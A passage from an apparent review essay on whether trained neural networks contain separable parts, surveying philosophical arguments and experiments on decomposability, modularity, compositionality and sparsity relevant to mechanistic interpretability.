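This is good evidence, but it covers only a family of ten neurons in the fifth layer of a network with 22 layers and more than five million parameters. Rabiza warns that complex networks may resemble non-decomposable systems, in which each component's behaviour depends heavily on many others. If they do, Rabiza suggests, researchers could study the overall pattern of connections instead of dividing the network into parts.

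### Five properties that are easy to confuse

People who discuss the parts of a network use several words interchangeably. The table defines the property each word refers to and gives an example that has that property but lacks the one in the next row. The last example lacks the property in the first row.

| Property | What it requires | Example that lacks the next property |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable | The computation divides into smaller ones that are simpler to describe than the whole | Each wheel in a mechanical watch has a job that a watchmaker can describe, but taking out one wheel stops the others from doing theirs |
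| Modular | Changing or removing one part has little effect on the work of the others | Deleting an entry from a phrasebook leaves every other entry usable, but the entries do not combine to make new sentences |
| Compositional | Simple parts combine in regular ways to produce more complex results | A circuit for adding eight-digit binary numbers combines eight one-digit adders, and all eight work on every sum |
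| Sparse | Each input uses only a few of the parts | A program sends each input to one of a thousand small networks, each of them a tangle that nobody can describe |
| Interpretable | A person can understand the computation | "Double the input" is easy to understand but has no smaller parts |

These properties do not exactly match the three claims in the first section. Existence is close to decomposability. Separability, the claim that researchers can understand each part largely on its own, is weaker than modularity. For example, a watchmaker can work out how one wheel turns the next by counting teeth, even though the watch stops without either wheel. Recomposition does not require compositionality, because the full set of entries reproduces the phrasebook exactly even though the phrasebook is not compositional.

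Evidence about one property can therefore mislead people about another. If an experiment finds that only a few components are active on each input, the network is sparse with respect to those components, but they may still be impossible to describe. A network that stops working when any component is removed is not modular with respect to those components, but its parts may be easy to describe, like those of the watch.

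### Three jobs that share two numbers

The two-job network came apart cleanly once the researcher found the right directions. Adding one more job can make this impossible. Suppose that one layer of a network holds two numbers, *a* and *b*, from which three later neurons compute

first output = ReLU(*a*)
second output = ReLU(*b*)
third output = ReLU(*a* + *b*).

Each job is simple to state, but removing any direction from the two-number layer damages at least two of the three jobs. The first job depends on the direction (1, 0), the second on (0, 1) and the third on (1, 1). Removing a direction damages every job whose own direction is not at right angles to it, and in two dimensions no direction is at right angles to more than one of these three. The table shows the outputs for *a* = 1 and *b* = 2.

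| Direction removed | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Removing the direction (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, −1) damages two jobs, and removing any other direction damages all three. When *a* and *b* are both positive, any two of the outputs determine *a* and *b*, and therefore the third output, so no change of any kind to the two numbers can alter only one output.

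We can put this in Simon's terms with a matrix of the overlaps between the jobs' directions, where the overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions. The first and second jobs have an overlap of 0, but the third has an overlap of about 0.71 with each of them. Reordering the jobs can't divide the matrix into separate blocks, because the third job is strongly linked to both of the others.

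The jobs can be separated elsewhere in the network. Deleting the neuron that computes the third output removes only the third job. The jobs could also be separated in the two-number layer if it had room for a third number and used it to hold *a* + *b*. So whether these jobs are separable depends partly on which layer a researcher examines and how many numbers that layer can hold.

This network is decomposable, since three short formulas describe it exactly, but its two-number layer is not modular. Each ablation disturbs several behaviours at once, but someone who guesses the three formulas can predict every row of the table. A researcher who had only the ablation results might miss this and decide that the layer had no separable parts. Widespread damage from an ablation is therefore weak evidence against the existence of parts until researchers have also tried to predict the damage.

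### A network of beliefs

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that certain neural networks have no separable parts of one important kind. They were writing about connectionist models, which use neural networks to explain how the mind works, and contrasted them with folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want.

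Ramsey and colleagues argued that folk psychology treats beliefs as separate items. Someone can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A detective may believe that the hotel a butler mentioned is closed and that the butler's train no longer runs. Either belief would support the conclusion that the butler is lying, but the detective may reason from only the first. Ramsey and colleagues used the term *propositional modularity* for the view that beliefs are discrete states that each have a meaning and can cause things. Many older models of memory fit this view. In a semantic network, for example, every stored proposition has its own node, so a modeller can delete one without changing the rest.

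To show the contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 inputs, which encoded the sentence, four hidden neurons and one output. They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network consists of only 68 weights and 5 biases, which are constants that the neurons add to their totals. They argued that many of these numbers contribute to each answer, and that each number contributes to many answers. They concluded that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in a given answer.

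They also trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as storing the new fact. Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like this, then beliefs, like phlogiston (the substance chemists once thought burning things released), do not exist. They did not claim that human memory does work like this.

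Widespread differences between the weights of A and B are weak evidence about how B stores the extra fact. Training usually starts from random weights, and two networks that learn exactly the same sentences from different starting points can end up with very different weights.

Single sentences may also be the wrong parts to look for. All 16 answers follow from the rule that dogs and cats have fur, paws, fleas and legs, while fish have scales, fins and gills. When Ramsey and colleagues tested Network A on two sentences that were not in its training data, it accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", as the rule predicts. If the network learned something like this rule, it could have one part that registers whether the animal is a fish, another that registers whether the property belongs to fish, and a third that compares the two, but none of these parts would be the belief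 that dogs have fur.

A network might have clear parts for concepts but none for beliefs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers need to find both. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete thought could be a goal, a belief or a supposition.

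Ramsey and colleagues themselves discussed several replies to their argument, including that the network may store its propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence and leave the others intact. They conceded that a network might contain such a hidden code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that this was likely. The two-job network shows how such a code can escape notice, but not that networks trained on real tasks contain one, which mechanistic interpretability has to establish.

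Another reply is that a belief is the pattern of activations that a sentence produces in the four hidden neurons. Ramsey and colleagues answered that people keep their beliefs while asleep, whereas an activation pattern disappears when the next input arrives. A critic can then say that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Chalmers similarly places a model's active attitudes in its activations and its dormant ones in its weights. But Ramsey and colleagues objected that the dispositions in Network A are not separable, because the same weights produce all of them, so one cannot be active while another is inactive. This objection would fail if the weights could be split into parts that act independently.

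In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) argued that shared weights do not imply inseparable beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues had assumed that when the neurons and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode must be active too. Forster and Saidel built a small network as a counterexample. One could respond that a representation that can act alone is not truly distributed. That objection matters to the philosophical dispute, but much less to someone trying to take a network apart. They only need the representation to be separable, however many neurons it involves.

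Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that a belief could be discrete and have effects even if nothing discrete in the network corresponds to it. Geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as a single item with its own effect on the body, although the chemical structures that make it up may have no single role in biochemistry. Beliefs could relate to a network's weights in the same way. Egan thinks folk psychology involves no claim about how the brain realises beliefs.

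Egan's reply is a good defence of beliefs, but it does little to support mechanistic interpretability. If Egan is right, a belief can be real and cause behaviour even if it matches nothing in the network that a researcher could pick out, describe and remove. People could then still explain the network's behaviour by its beliefs, as they do with one another, even if reverse engineering it part by part failed.

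## Reasons to expect separable parts in a trained network

Researchers rely mainly on four arguments for expecting separable parts in a trained network. The arguments are based on what people need to understand a network, the structure of the tasks it learns, the way complex systems form, and how few of the network's weights matter on any one input. The first is a reason to look for parts, while the other three are meant to show that the parts probably exist.

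### What understanding requires

Olah wants to break activations into independent pieces because a layer's activations, like a network's inputs, have too many possible combinations to study one by one. Suppose a layer records 100 yes-or-no properties of the input, which can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. If each property has the same effect whatever the others are, a researcher has only 200 cases to study, two for each property. If the properties interact only in pairs, there are 4,950 pairs with four cases each, or 19,800 cases in total, which is still feasible. If the effect of each property depends on all the others, the researcher has to study all 10³⁰ combinations.

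Olah thinks that even realistic inputs vary in too many ways, since almost any object could enter a photograph from any side. He was once invested in the idea that a researcher only needs to understand the network on realistic inputs and can ignore most arrays of pixels, which look like static. Researchers can avoid this variation by studying toy networks with few inputs or a large network's behaviour near a single input, but neither approach explains what a large network does in general.

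Even if all this is right, it shows only that a network has independent parts if people can understand it in this way, and they may not be able to. *Book Review*, an essay on the textbook *Design Principles of Biological Circuits*, includes an anecdote about a biologist who used simulated evolution to produce an electronic circuit and then asked an electrical engineer to work out what it did. The engineer refused, "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans". The engineer may have given up too soon, but the circuit would not have independent parts just because someone needed to understand it.

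Defenders can reply that they hold the assumption as a working rule, not a belief. A researcher can search for parts without being confident that they exist, as long as finding them would be valuable enough to justify the effort. In The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda calls the field's attitude a "bold hypothesis" and says, "I'm going to assume there is some actual structure here."

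People can drop a working rule without refuting anything. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving practical safety problems directly. The team evidently expected the new approach to be more productive, but networks could still have parts. For the same reason, someone who holds the assumption only as a working rule can't use it as evidence, for example by rejecting an account of a network because it mentions no parts.

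### What the task requires

Nanda adds that the structure exists because the model learns an algorithm, which is a reason to believe in the structure as well as look for it. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, develop a mathematical argument along these lines that can be applied to the parts of a network.

1. A computer can carry out the tasks that networks learn in a manageable number of steps.
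2. Any function that a computer can compute in a manageable number of steps can be built from simple functions that each have few inputs.
3. A deep network that follows this structure needs far fewer parameters than a shallow network that ignores it.
4. So a network that performs such a task well has probably found a structure of this kind.

Here a "manageable" number of steps is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Danhofer and colleagues call a function compositionally sparse if it is a combination of a manageable number of simple functions, each with at most a small constant number of inputs. The product of eight numbers is an example, because it can be computed with seven multiplications of two numbers each.

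Danhofer and colleagues prove the second premise, and Poggio (2025) outlines the proof in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works on a tape of symbols. Its action at each step depends only on its current state and a fixed number of symbols. Writing out a whole run step by step therefore gives a circuit of logic gates with at most three inputs each, and the circuit is small if the run is short.

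The third premise rests on earlier theorems about how many parameters a network needs to approximate a function of *d* inputs to within an error of *ε*. Leaving out constant factors, a network with one hidden layer may need *ε*⁻ᵈ parameters, while a deep network that matches the function's structure needs only *d* × *ε*⁻². With eight inputs and an error of 0.1, these formulas give 100 million and 800 parameters.

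The theorem about computable functions gives less support to mechanistic interpretability than it seems to. The parts it guarantees can be as small as logic gates, which are about the size of the single multiplications and additions that make up any network. The theorem also applies to networks with random weights, because a computer can run those easily too. We therefore need another reason to expect training to produce parts larger than gates.

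The step to the conclusion is also uncertain, because a compositional task can have a non-compositional solution. If the eight numbers are positive, for instance, a network could add their logarithms and convert the total back, without multiplying any two of them. A network that does multiply in pairs could still group the eight numbers in any of 429 ways without changing their order. Danhofer and colleagues list as open questions which decomposition a network would learn, and whether it could learn one at all through gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the network's error.

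Some compositional functions are very hard to learn. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can use input-output examples alone to learn every function that has a small circuit.

Danhofer and colleagues reply that the tasks people care about may be easier than the worst case. In some functions, complicated terms build on simpler ones, and researchers have proved that gradient descent can learn these functions efficiently in specially designed networks. Ordinary text also contains many intermediate steps of reasoning, so a language model is trained on examples of the simple functions as well as the finished answers.

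Some trained networks also use intermediate steps. Danhofer and colleagues point to a study in which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model represented Texas internally before it answered "Austin". In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found circle detectors built from curve detectors, and dog-head detectors built from detectors for eyes, snouts and fur. These cases show that gradient descent can find compositional solutions, but they don't show how often it does.

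Whether a network learns a compositional solution or a shortcut can depend on its training data, according to Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They trained networks on families of logic tasks in which the answer to each "child" task combines the answer to a "parent" task with one further calculation. When child questions were 1.1 times as frequent as parent questions, the networks learned the parent tasks first and could build on them. When the tasks were the same but child questions were five times as frequent, the networks learned most of the child tasks first, and their errors fell in the pattern expected if they had learned each child task directly. This evidence about what happened inside the networks is indirect, because Minniti and colleagues inferred the shortcuts from the order of learning and the errors.

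A network that learns shortcuts can still have separable parts. If it learned each child task separately, it would resemble the phrasebook in the previous section, which has separable entries but does not combine them. A non-compositional solution therefore counts against separability only if the network's shortcuts are also entangled with each other.

### Whether networks learn skills one at a time

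The task might also favour separable parts if networks learn it in separate units. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that many tasks, including predicting text, break down into indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. In their model, a network has either learned a given quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

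They use this idea to explain a regularity in training. As networks grow, their loss, the measure of error that training reduces, falls smoothly along a curve called a power law. Michaud and colleagues suppose that the *k*th most useful quantum matters on a share of examples proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1), for some positive number *α*. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta then has

remaining loss ∝ *n*^−*α*,

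where the remaining loss is the part that learning more quanta could still remove.

To test the idea that a network learns separate skills, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks appeared much more often than others. The loss on each task stayed level and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly. A smooth fall in average loss is therefore compatible with learning one skill at a time. But these tasks were separate by design, so the experiment doesn't establish whether text has the same structure.

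The evidence from language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that some words became predictable at one particular size, but predictions of most words improved at several sizes. They think this is because most predictions draw on many quanta, but they acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but proposes different rules for how long each takes to learn, partly because the original model usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training.

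Michaud and colleagues used gradients to look for quanta inside a small language model. The gradient for a prediction lists how much a small change in each weight would affect the loss on that prediction. If two predictions use the same machinery, their gradients should be similar. They sorted 10,000 predictions into 400 groups with similar gradients, and many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. When they arranged the similarities in a square table, ordered by group, blocks appeared along the diagonal, as in Simon's matrix of rooms and cubicles.

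This is some evidence that different skills use different weights, though the blocks were more distinct for some groups than for others. Similar gradients don't show how a skill works or whether someone could remove it without damaging others. A network can also acquire a skill suddenly and still store it in weights that many other skills use.

Michaud and colleagues write that if the hypothesis is true, understanding a network reduces to listing its quanta. That list could be extremely long. They measured an *α* of about 0.083 for language models, so in their model, halving the remaining loss takes 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many quanta. A researcher who had correctly described the hundred most useful quanta would need to describe about 420,000 in total to halve the loss that the first hundred leave unexplained. Lillicrap and Kording worried about the same long tail in Go, and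 it could occur even in a network whose parts are perfectly separable.

### How complex systems form

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon uses a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why complex systems tend to have stable parts. Each watch has 1,000 pieces, and customers keep interrupting the watchmakers by phone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora makes stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses very little work when he is interrupted.

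Suppose each addition to a watch has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted. Tempus then needs about 2.3 million additions on average to finish one watch, while Hora needs only about 1,200. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long, although Simon estimated about 4,000. The finished watches are equally good, but a watch made of stable units is much easier to build.

To extend this argument to neural networks, one has to assume three things.

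1. Systems that form through many small changes reach a good design sooner if they have stable parts.
2. Training is a process of this kind.
3. The advantage of stable parts is large enough to influence which network training produces.

Simulated evolution supports the first assumption when goals keep changing but always combine the same subproblems. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved small networks towards such goals. The networks became modular and adapted quickly to new goals, while networks that evolved towards a fixed goal did neither.

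Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, showed that modules can also evolve under a fixed goal if selection favours networks with fewer and shorter connections. Their networks received eight pixels and had to detect whether the left and right halves both contained a certain kind of pattern. Selection depended only on accuracy in some trials, and also favoured fewer and shorter connections in others. After 25,000 generations, Clune and colleagues measured modularity with *Q*, a standard score that is higher when more connections lie within clusters of neurons than chance would predict. They then took networks that had reached perfect accuracy and gave them a new goal, detecting a pattern in either half.

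| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median modularity, *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median generations needed to adapt to the new goal | 65 | 3 |

The task separates into a left half and a right half, but no network that evolved for performance alone divided its wiring that way. When Clune and colleagues searched more widely, they found networks that performed perfectly at many levels of modularity, so selecting for performance alone did little to favor modular ones. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result for hierarchy, where small modules combine into larger ones. Without a connection cost, hierarchical networks did not evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

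These results become an objection when applied to ordinary training, which usually lacks the conditions behind them. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, and an engineer can interrupt it without losing progress, since the computer can save every weight and continue later. The goal is usually fixed, and there is usually no penalty for having more connections. Many training runs do penalise large weights, but the usual penalty is the sum of their squares, which does not favour fewer connections. In the two-job network from earlier, the squares of the eight weights add up to 4, as they do in the neat version, where four of the weights are zero. A penalty on the sum of the weights' sizes would favour the neat version, where that sum is 4 rather than 5.6. Danhofer and colleagues mention that training may need this penalty to find compositional structure reliably.

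The neat and tangled versions of the two-job network contain the same two separable jobs, but only the neat version has separate wiring. Some of the networks that Clune and colleagues classed as non-modular could therefore have had separable parts along directions that *Q* does not measure. Clusters in the wiring also do not always correspond to separate jobs, since connection costs raised *Q* even on a task that required information from all eight pixels together.

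Another reply is that training has its own version of Hora's stable units, because a computation that a network has already learned can make the next one easier. Minniti and colleagues give the example of computing *x*⁸, which is hard to learn directly but easier for a network that has learned to square a number and can do so three times. They derive an approximate rule for the time it takes to learn a new unit:

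learning time ∝ difficulty given what the network already knows ÷ share of examples that need the unit.

But the derivation assumes that examples that don't need the unit have no consistent effect on the weights that build it. This comes close to assuming that the units are separable, so the rule isn't independent evidence that they are.

Training a language model also resembles optimizing for changing goals, in that different texts require different combinations of grammar, facts and arithmetic. But training mixes these texts together instead of switching from one goal to another over time. It is an open question whether mixing has the same effect as switching.

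### Evolved and trained versions of one image

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks produced by evolution with networks produced by gradient descent. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by choosing the ones they liked. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every position draws one image. A researcher can also draw each hidden neuron's output at every position to see how the network builds up the image.

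Kumar and colleagues trained a network by gradient descent to draw the same skull as one of the evolved networks, and found that its hidden neurons formed a far less orderly set of pictures. They call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles a single concept in several disconnected places, as if a programmer had copied the same code into many files. "Entangled" means that things which should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the leaves in the background. The evolved networks came closer to having one mechanism for each concept, with little interference between mechanisms. Changing their weights was also much more likely to vary the image in a meaningful way.

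This seriously challenges the argument from how systems form, because it suggests that the order may come from a kind of search that ordinary training does not use. But the two procedures differed in several ways. The evolved networks started small, grew over many generations and had no fixed target, while gradient descent trained a fixed architecture to match a single target image. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fixed target may contribute more to the disorder than gradient descent does, and they expect that evolution towards a fixed target would also produce disorder. They acknowledge that drawing a single image is a toy problem.

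Evidence from much larger networks trained by gradient descent points the other way. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99 per cent were in a version with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data. This makes it hard to maintain that gradient descent always produces a mess. It does not rule out fracture, though, because a network could spread one concept over several neurons that each look clear.

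The comparison with evolution also raises the question of what training selects. In biology, selection acts on whole organisms and, through them, on genes. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), an essay by CarolusRenniusVitellius on how to reconcile circuits with gradient descent, offers two pictures of where circuits come from, "prune" and "precipitate". In their everyday senses, pruning removes some of what is already there, while precipitation forms a solid out of a solution. If training mostly removed things, researchers might find early forms of a circuit in the untrained network, but they would find none for a circuit that formed during training.

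CarolusRenniusVitellius began with a view called circuit Darwinism, in which circuits are units of selection that might even protect themselves from gradient descent, and still has some sympathy for it. But the essay argues that this view skips the hard part of defining which pieces of a network count as one circuit. The same problem affects any argument that separable parts exist because training selects for them. Gradient descent acts on individual weights, so treating circuits as the things that survive or disappear already assumes that the network divides into circuits.

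### Selective use

The remaining argument is that if a network uses different weights for different inputs, it probably has different parts for different jobs. When a neuron's ReLU outputs zero on an input, the neuron's outgoing weights don't affect the network's output for that input. If 950 of the 1,000 neurons in a layer output zero, 95 per cent of the layer's outgoing weights have no effect.

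Weights can also have no effect when every neuron is active. In the two-job network, the input *a* = 0, *b* = 2 gives hidden values of −1.6 and 1.2. The first output multiplies these by 0.6 and 0.8, giving −0.96 and +0.96, which cancel. The first output depends only on the hidden values' component along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and here that component is zero. In a large network, many weights may have no effect for a given input because they respond only to directions in which that input produces no activation.

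Some connections may hardly ever matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses the effective weights between features, which researchers calculate by following the paths from one feature to another through the network. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these weights went unused over millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. A large weight between two parts is therefore weak evidence that they interact, and a network may be closer to decomposable than it appears from its weights.

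All this supports sparsity but does not show that the parts are simple. If a layer has 100 neurons and each input activates ten, there are about 17 trillion possible groups of ten. A network could activate a different group for nearly every input, and each group could do something nobody can summarise.

Idle parts need not be independent either. A neuron that computes ReLU(*a* − *b*) outputs zero when *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so it looks irrelevant. But if a researcher ablates the component that supplies *b*, setting *b* to zero, the neuron outputs 1 and starts to affect later computation. The neuron was idle only because that component was active. Setting the neuron's weight on *b* to zero would also have activated it, so that weight was not fully idle.

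Sparse use can still make a network easier to study if the same small groups of components become active repeatedly. A researcher can then examine one group at a time and compare the inputs that activate it. But this also depends on someone being able to describe the groups.

In a further experiment, Minniti and colleagues found sparsely used parts but could describe only some of them simply. They trained a small transformer to turn numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six", and built a simplified model of it with 39 small units that write to the residual stream. The simplified model's top choice for the next word matched the transformer's about 85 per cent of the time, and it used about six units per prediction on average. They then tried to describe when each unit is active, using one or two simple properties such as the previous word or the position in the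 number. These descriptions passed their accuracy threshold for 23 units and failed for the other 16, even though the task follows a short list of known rules.

Whether a network uses its parts sparsely and whether those parts can be described simply need separate tests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately and reports that the neurons of language models are sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

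## Experiments that look for modules

Several research groups have searched trained networks for modules, meaning parts whose removal has little effect on what the other parts do. Each group had to decide whether a module could be a set of neurons, a set of individual weights, or a set of directions in a layer's activations. A broader search can find modules that a narrower one would miss. It can also find apparent modules in a network that has none, so studies with broader searches depend more on their controls.

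### Early searches, 2020 to 2023

Most of the networks in the earliest of these studies are small by current standards. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for clusters in the connections between neurons. They represented each network as a graph in which every neuron is a point and every weight is a connection whose strength is the weight's absolute value. (In convolutional networks, which are often used for images, a whole channel of neurons counts as one point.) They then used an algorithm that divided the points into 12 clusters and tried to keep the connections between clusters weak.

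For comparison, they randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled network, repeating this 50 or 100 times per network. Shuffling keeps the same weights in each layer but destroys their arrangement, so if a trained network is more clustered than its shuffled versions, the arrangement must be responsible. The table shows the average share of a cluster's connection strength that goes to other clusters, which is the published score divided by 12.

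| Network and task | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits | 84% | 85% |
| The same, with dropout and pruning | 70% | 77% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| A VGG network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 68% | 32% |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and pruning here set 90 per cent of the weights to zero. The differences in the first four rows are statistically reliable but small. ResNet-50 keeps about two thirds of its connection strength inside clusters, but its shuffled versions do too, so the arrangement of its weights adds almost nothing to the clustering. In the last row, the trained network is much less clustered than its shuffled versions. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper on the same method, described trained networks as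 "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Clusters in a network's wiring need not match separate jobs, as with the evolved networks in the previous section. Filan and colleagues trained networks on random images with random labels. When the networks failed to learn the labels, their wiring was no more clustered than expected by chance. When the set was small enough for them to memorise, their wiring was about as clustered as that of networks trained on handwritten digits, although there was no rule to learn and no obvious way to divide the task.

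Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, objected that grouping neurons into clusters can miss the functions a network performs. Two functions can use the same neurons but different weights, so they searched among individual weights instead. They froze a trained network and then trained a mask, which marks each weight as kept or removed, so that the network could perform one chosen function with as few weights as possible. Reversing the mask removes those weights and shows what the network can do without them.

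Researchers have tested whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when a task requires the same function twice. In one experiment, a network learned to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs, and the network received one pair of numbers at a time, so a single adder could have computed both.

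| Weights kept | Correct on *a* + *b* | Correct on *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those found for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| All except those found for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues found that a network had learned addition twice, in two nearly independent places. When a network had to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. The researchers concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike.

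They found a similar lack of reuse in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of moves. They trained a network on all the commands, then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The surviving weights handled the subset but did badly on combinations with "jump", so the network must have had extra weights for those combinations, even though the same rules cover "walk twice" and "jump twice". This is weaker evidence than the adders provide, because a mask trained to keep few weights might discard a general rule when a shortcut that uses fewer weights is enough for the subset.

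So these networks had separable parts but often did not reuse them. A researcher could study each adder separately but would have to find and describe both.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used masks to look for the steps within a single task. Their networks saw four pictures and had to pick the odd one out. In one version, three pictures showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve this with one part that detects "inside" and another that detects "touching", or with templates that store both conditions together. Other versions involved the number of shapes, and a small language model did similar tasks about grammatical agreement.

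They trained a mask for each condition and tested it on 16 combinations of network, task and condition. In all 16, the weights that the mask kept did significantly better on their own condition than on the other one. If those weights formed a module, removing them should mainly hurt performance on their own condition, but this effect was statistically significant in only 8. In networks that had to check both number and contact, for instance, the "touching" detector seemed to be small and separable, while the mechanism for checking number was more spread out.

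Lepori and colleagues also ran the procedure on networks with random weights. For ResNet-50, three of the six results were no different from this control. A mask can isolate a working subnetwork even among random weights, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training. The researchers also chose the mask settings that gave the strongest separation on validation data, so their results are closer to a best case than an average. Still, most results overall beat the control, which suggests that ordinary training sometimes divides a task into the steps a person would choose.

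### Double dissociation in rotated networks

A search among neurons or weights cannot find jobs that lie along slanted directions, as in the two-job network. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, allowed for this possibility by looking for a double dissociation, neuroscience's standard evidence that two functions depend on separate parts of the brain. Damage to one region impairs the first function and spares the second, while damage to another region does the reverse. Neither result is enough alone, because the impaired function might just be more easily disrupted by any damage.

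They take the list of activations *h* in one layer and multiply it by a matrix *Q*, which gives a new list divided into three blocks:

*Qh* = (block for function A, block for function B, remainder).

They ablate a function by setting its block to zero and converting the list back into ordinary activations. They define three levels of modularity by what *Q* is allowed to do.

1. **Separate neurons.** *Q* may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons.
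2. **Separate subspaces after a rotation.** *Q* may rotate the activations, so a block can be a set of slanted directions, but the blocks must be at right angles to each other.
3. **Separate subspaces after a bounded linear map.** *Q* may also stretch and skew the activations, up to a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others.

Each level includes the previous one. The third can succeed where a rotation fails. For example, suppose a layer holds *h*₁ = *a* + 0.6*b* and *h*₂ = 0.8*b*. Raising *a* moves the activations along (1, 0), and raising *b* moves them along (0.6, 0.8). These directions are not at right angles, so no rotation can put them in separate blocks. A general linear map can separate them, because *h*₁ − 0.75*h*₂ equals *a* and 1.25*h*₂ equals *b*.

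Saha and colleagues score a double dissociation by its weakest point:

score = smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy − larger of the two unintended drops,

or zero if the result is negative. In one experiment, recurrent networks, which update their activations step by step as new input arrives, received noisy evidence about motion and colour and a signal that determined which one to report. They were right about 87 per cent of the time on both. Ablating the motion block lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on motion and 3.6 on colour. Ablating the colour block lowered it by 31.4 points on colour and 2.6 on motion. The score is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Since guessing is right half the time, a block whose removal reduced the network to guessing would lower accuracy by only about 0.37, so 0.28 is a fairly clean separation.

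This separation appeared only with a linear map. Reordering or rotating the neurons gave scores near zero, however many dimensions each block had.

Their main experiment used recurrent networks of 256 neurons, each trained on 11 tasks from cognitive neuroscience. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Both kinds were more than 95 per cent accurate on every task. The scores below are for two tasks that have no computation in common. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger.

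| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

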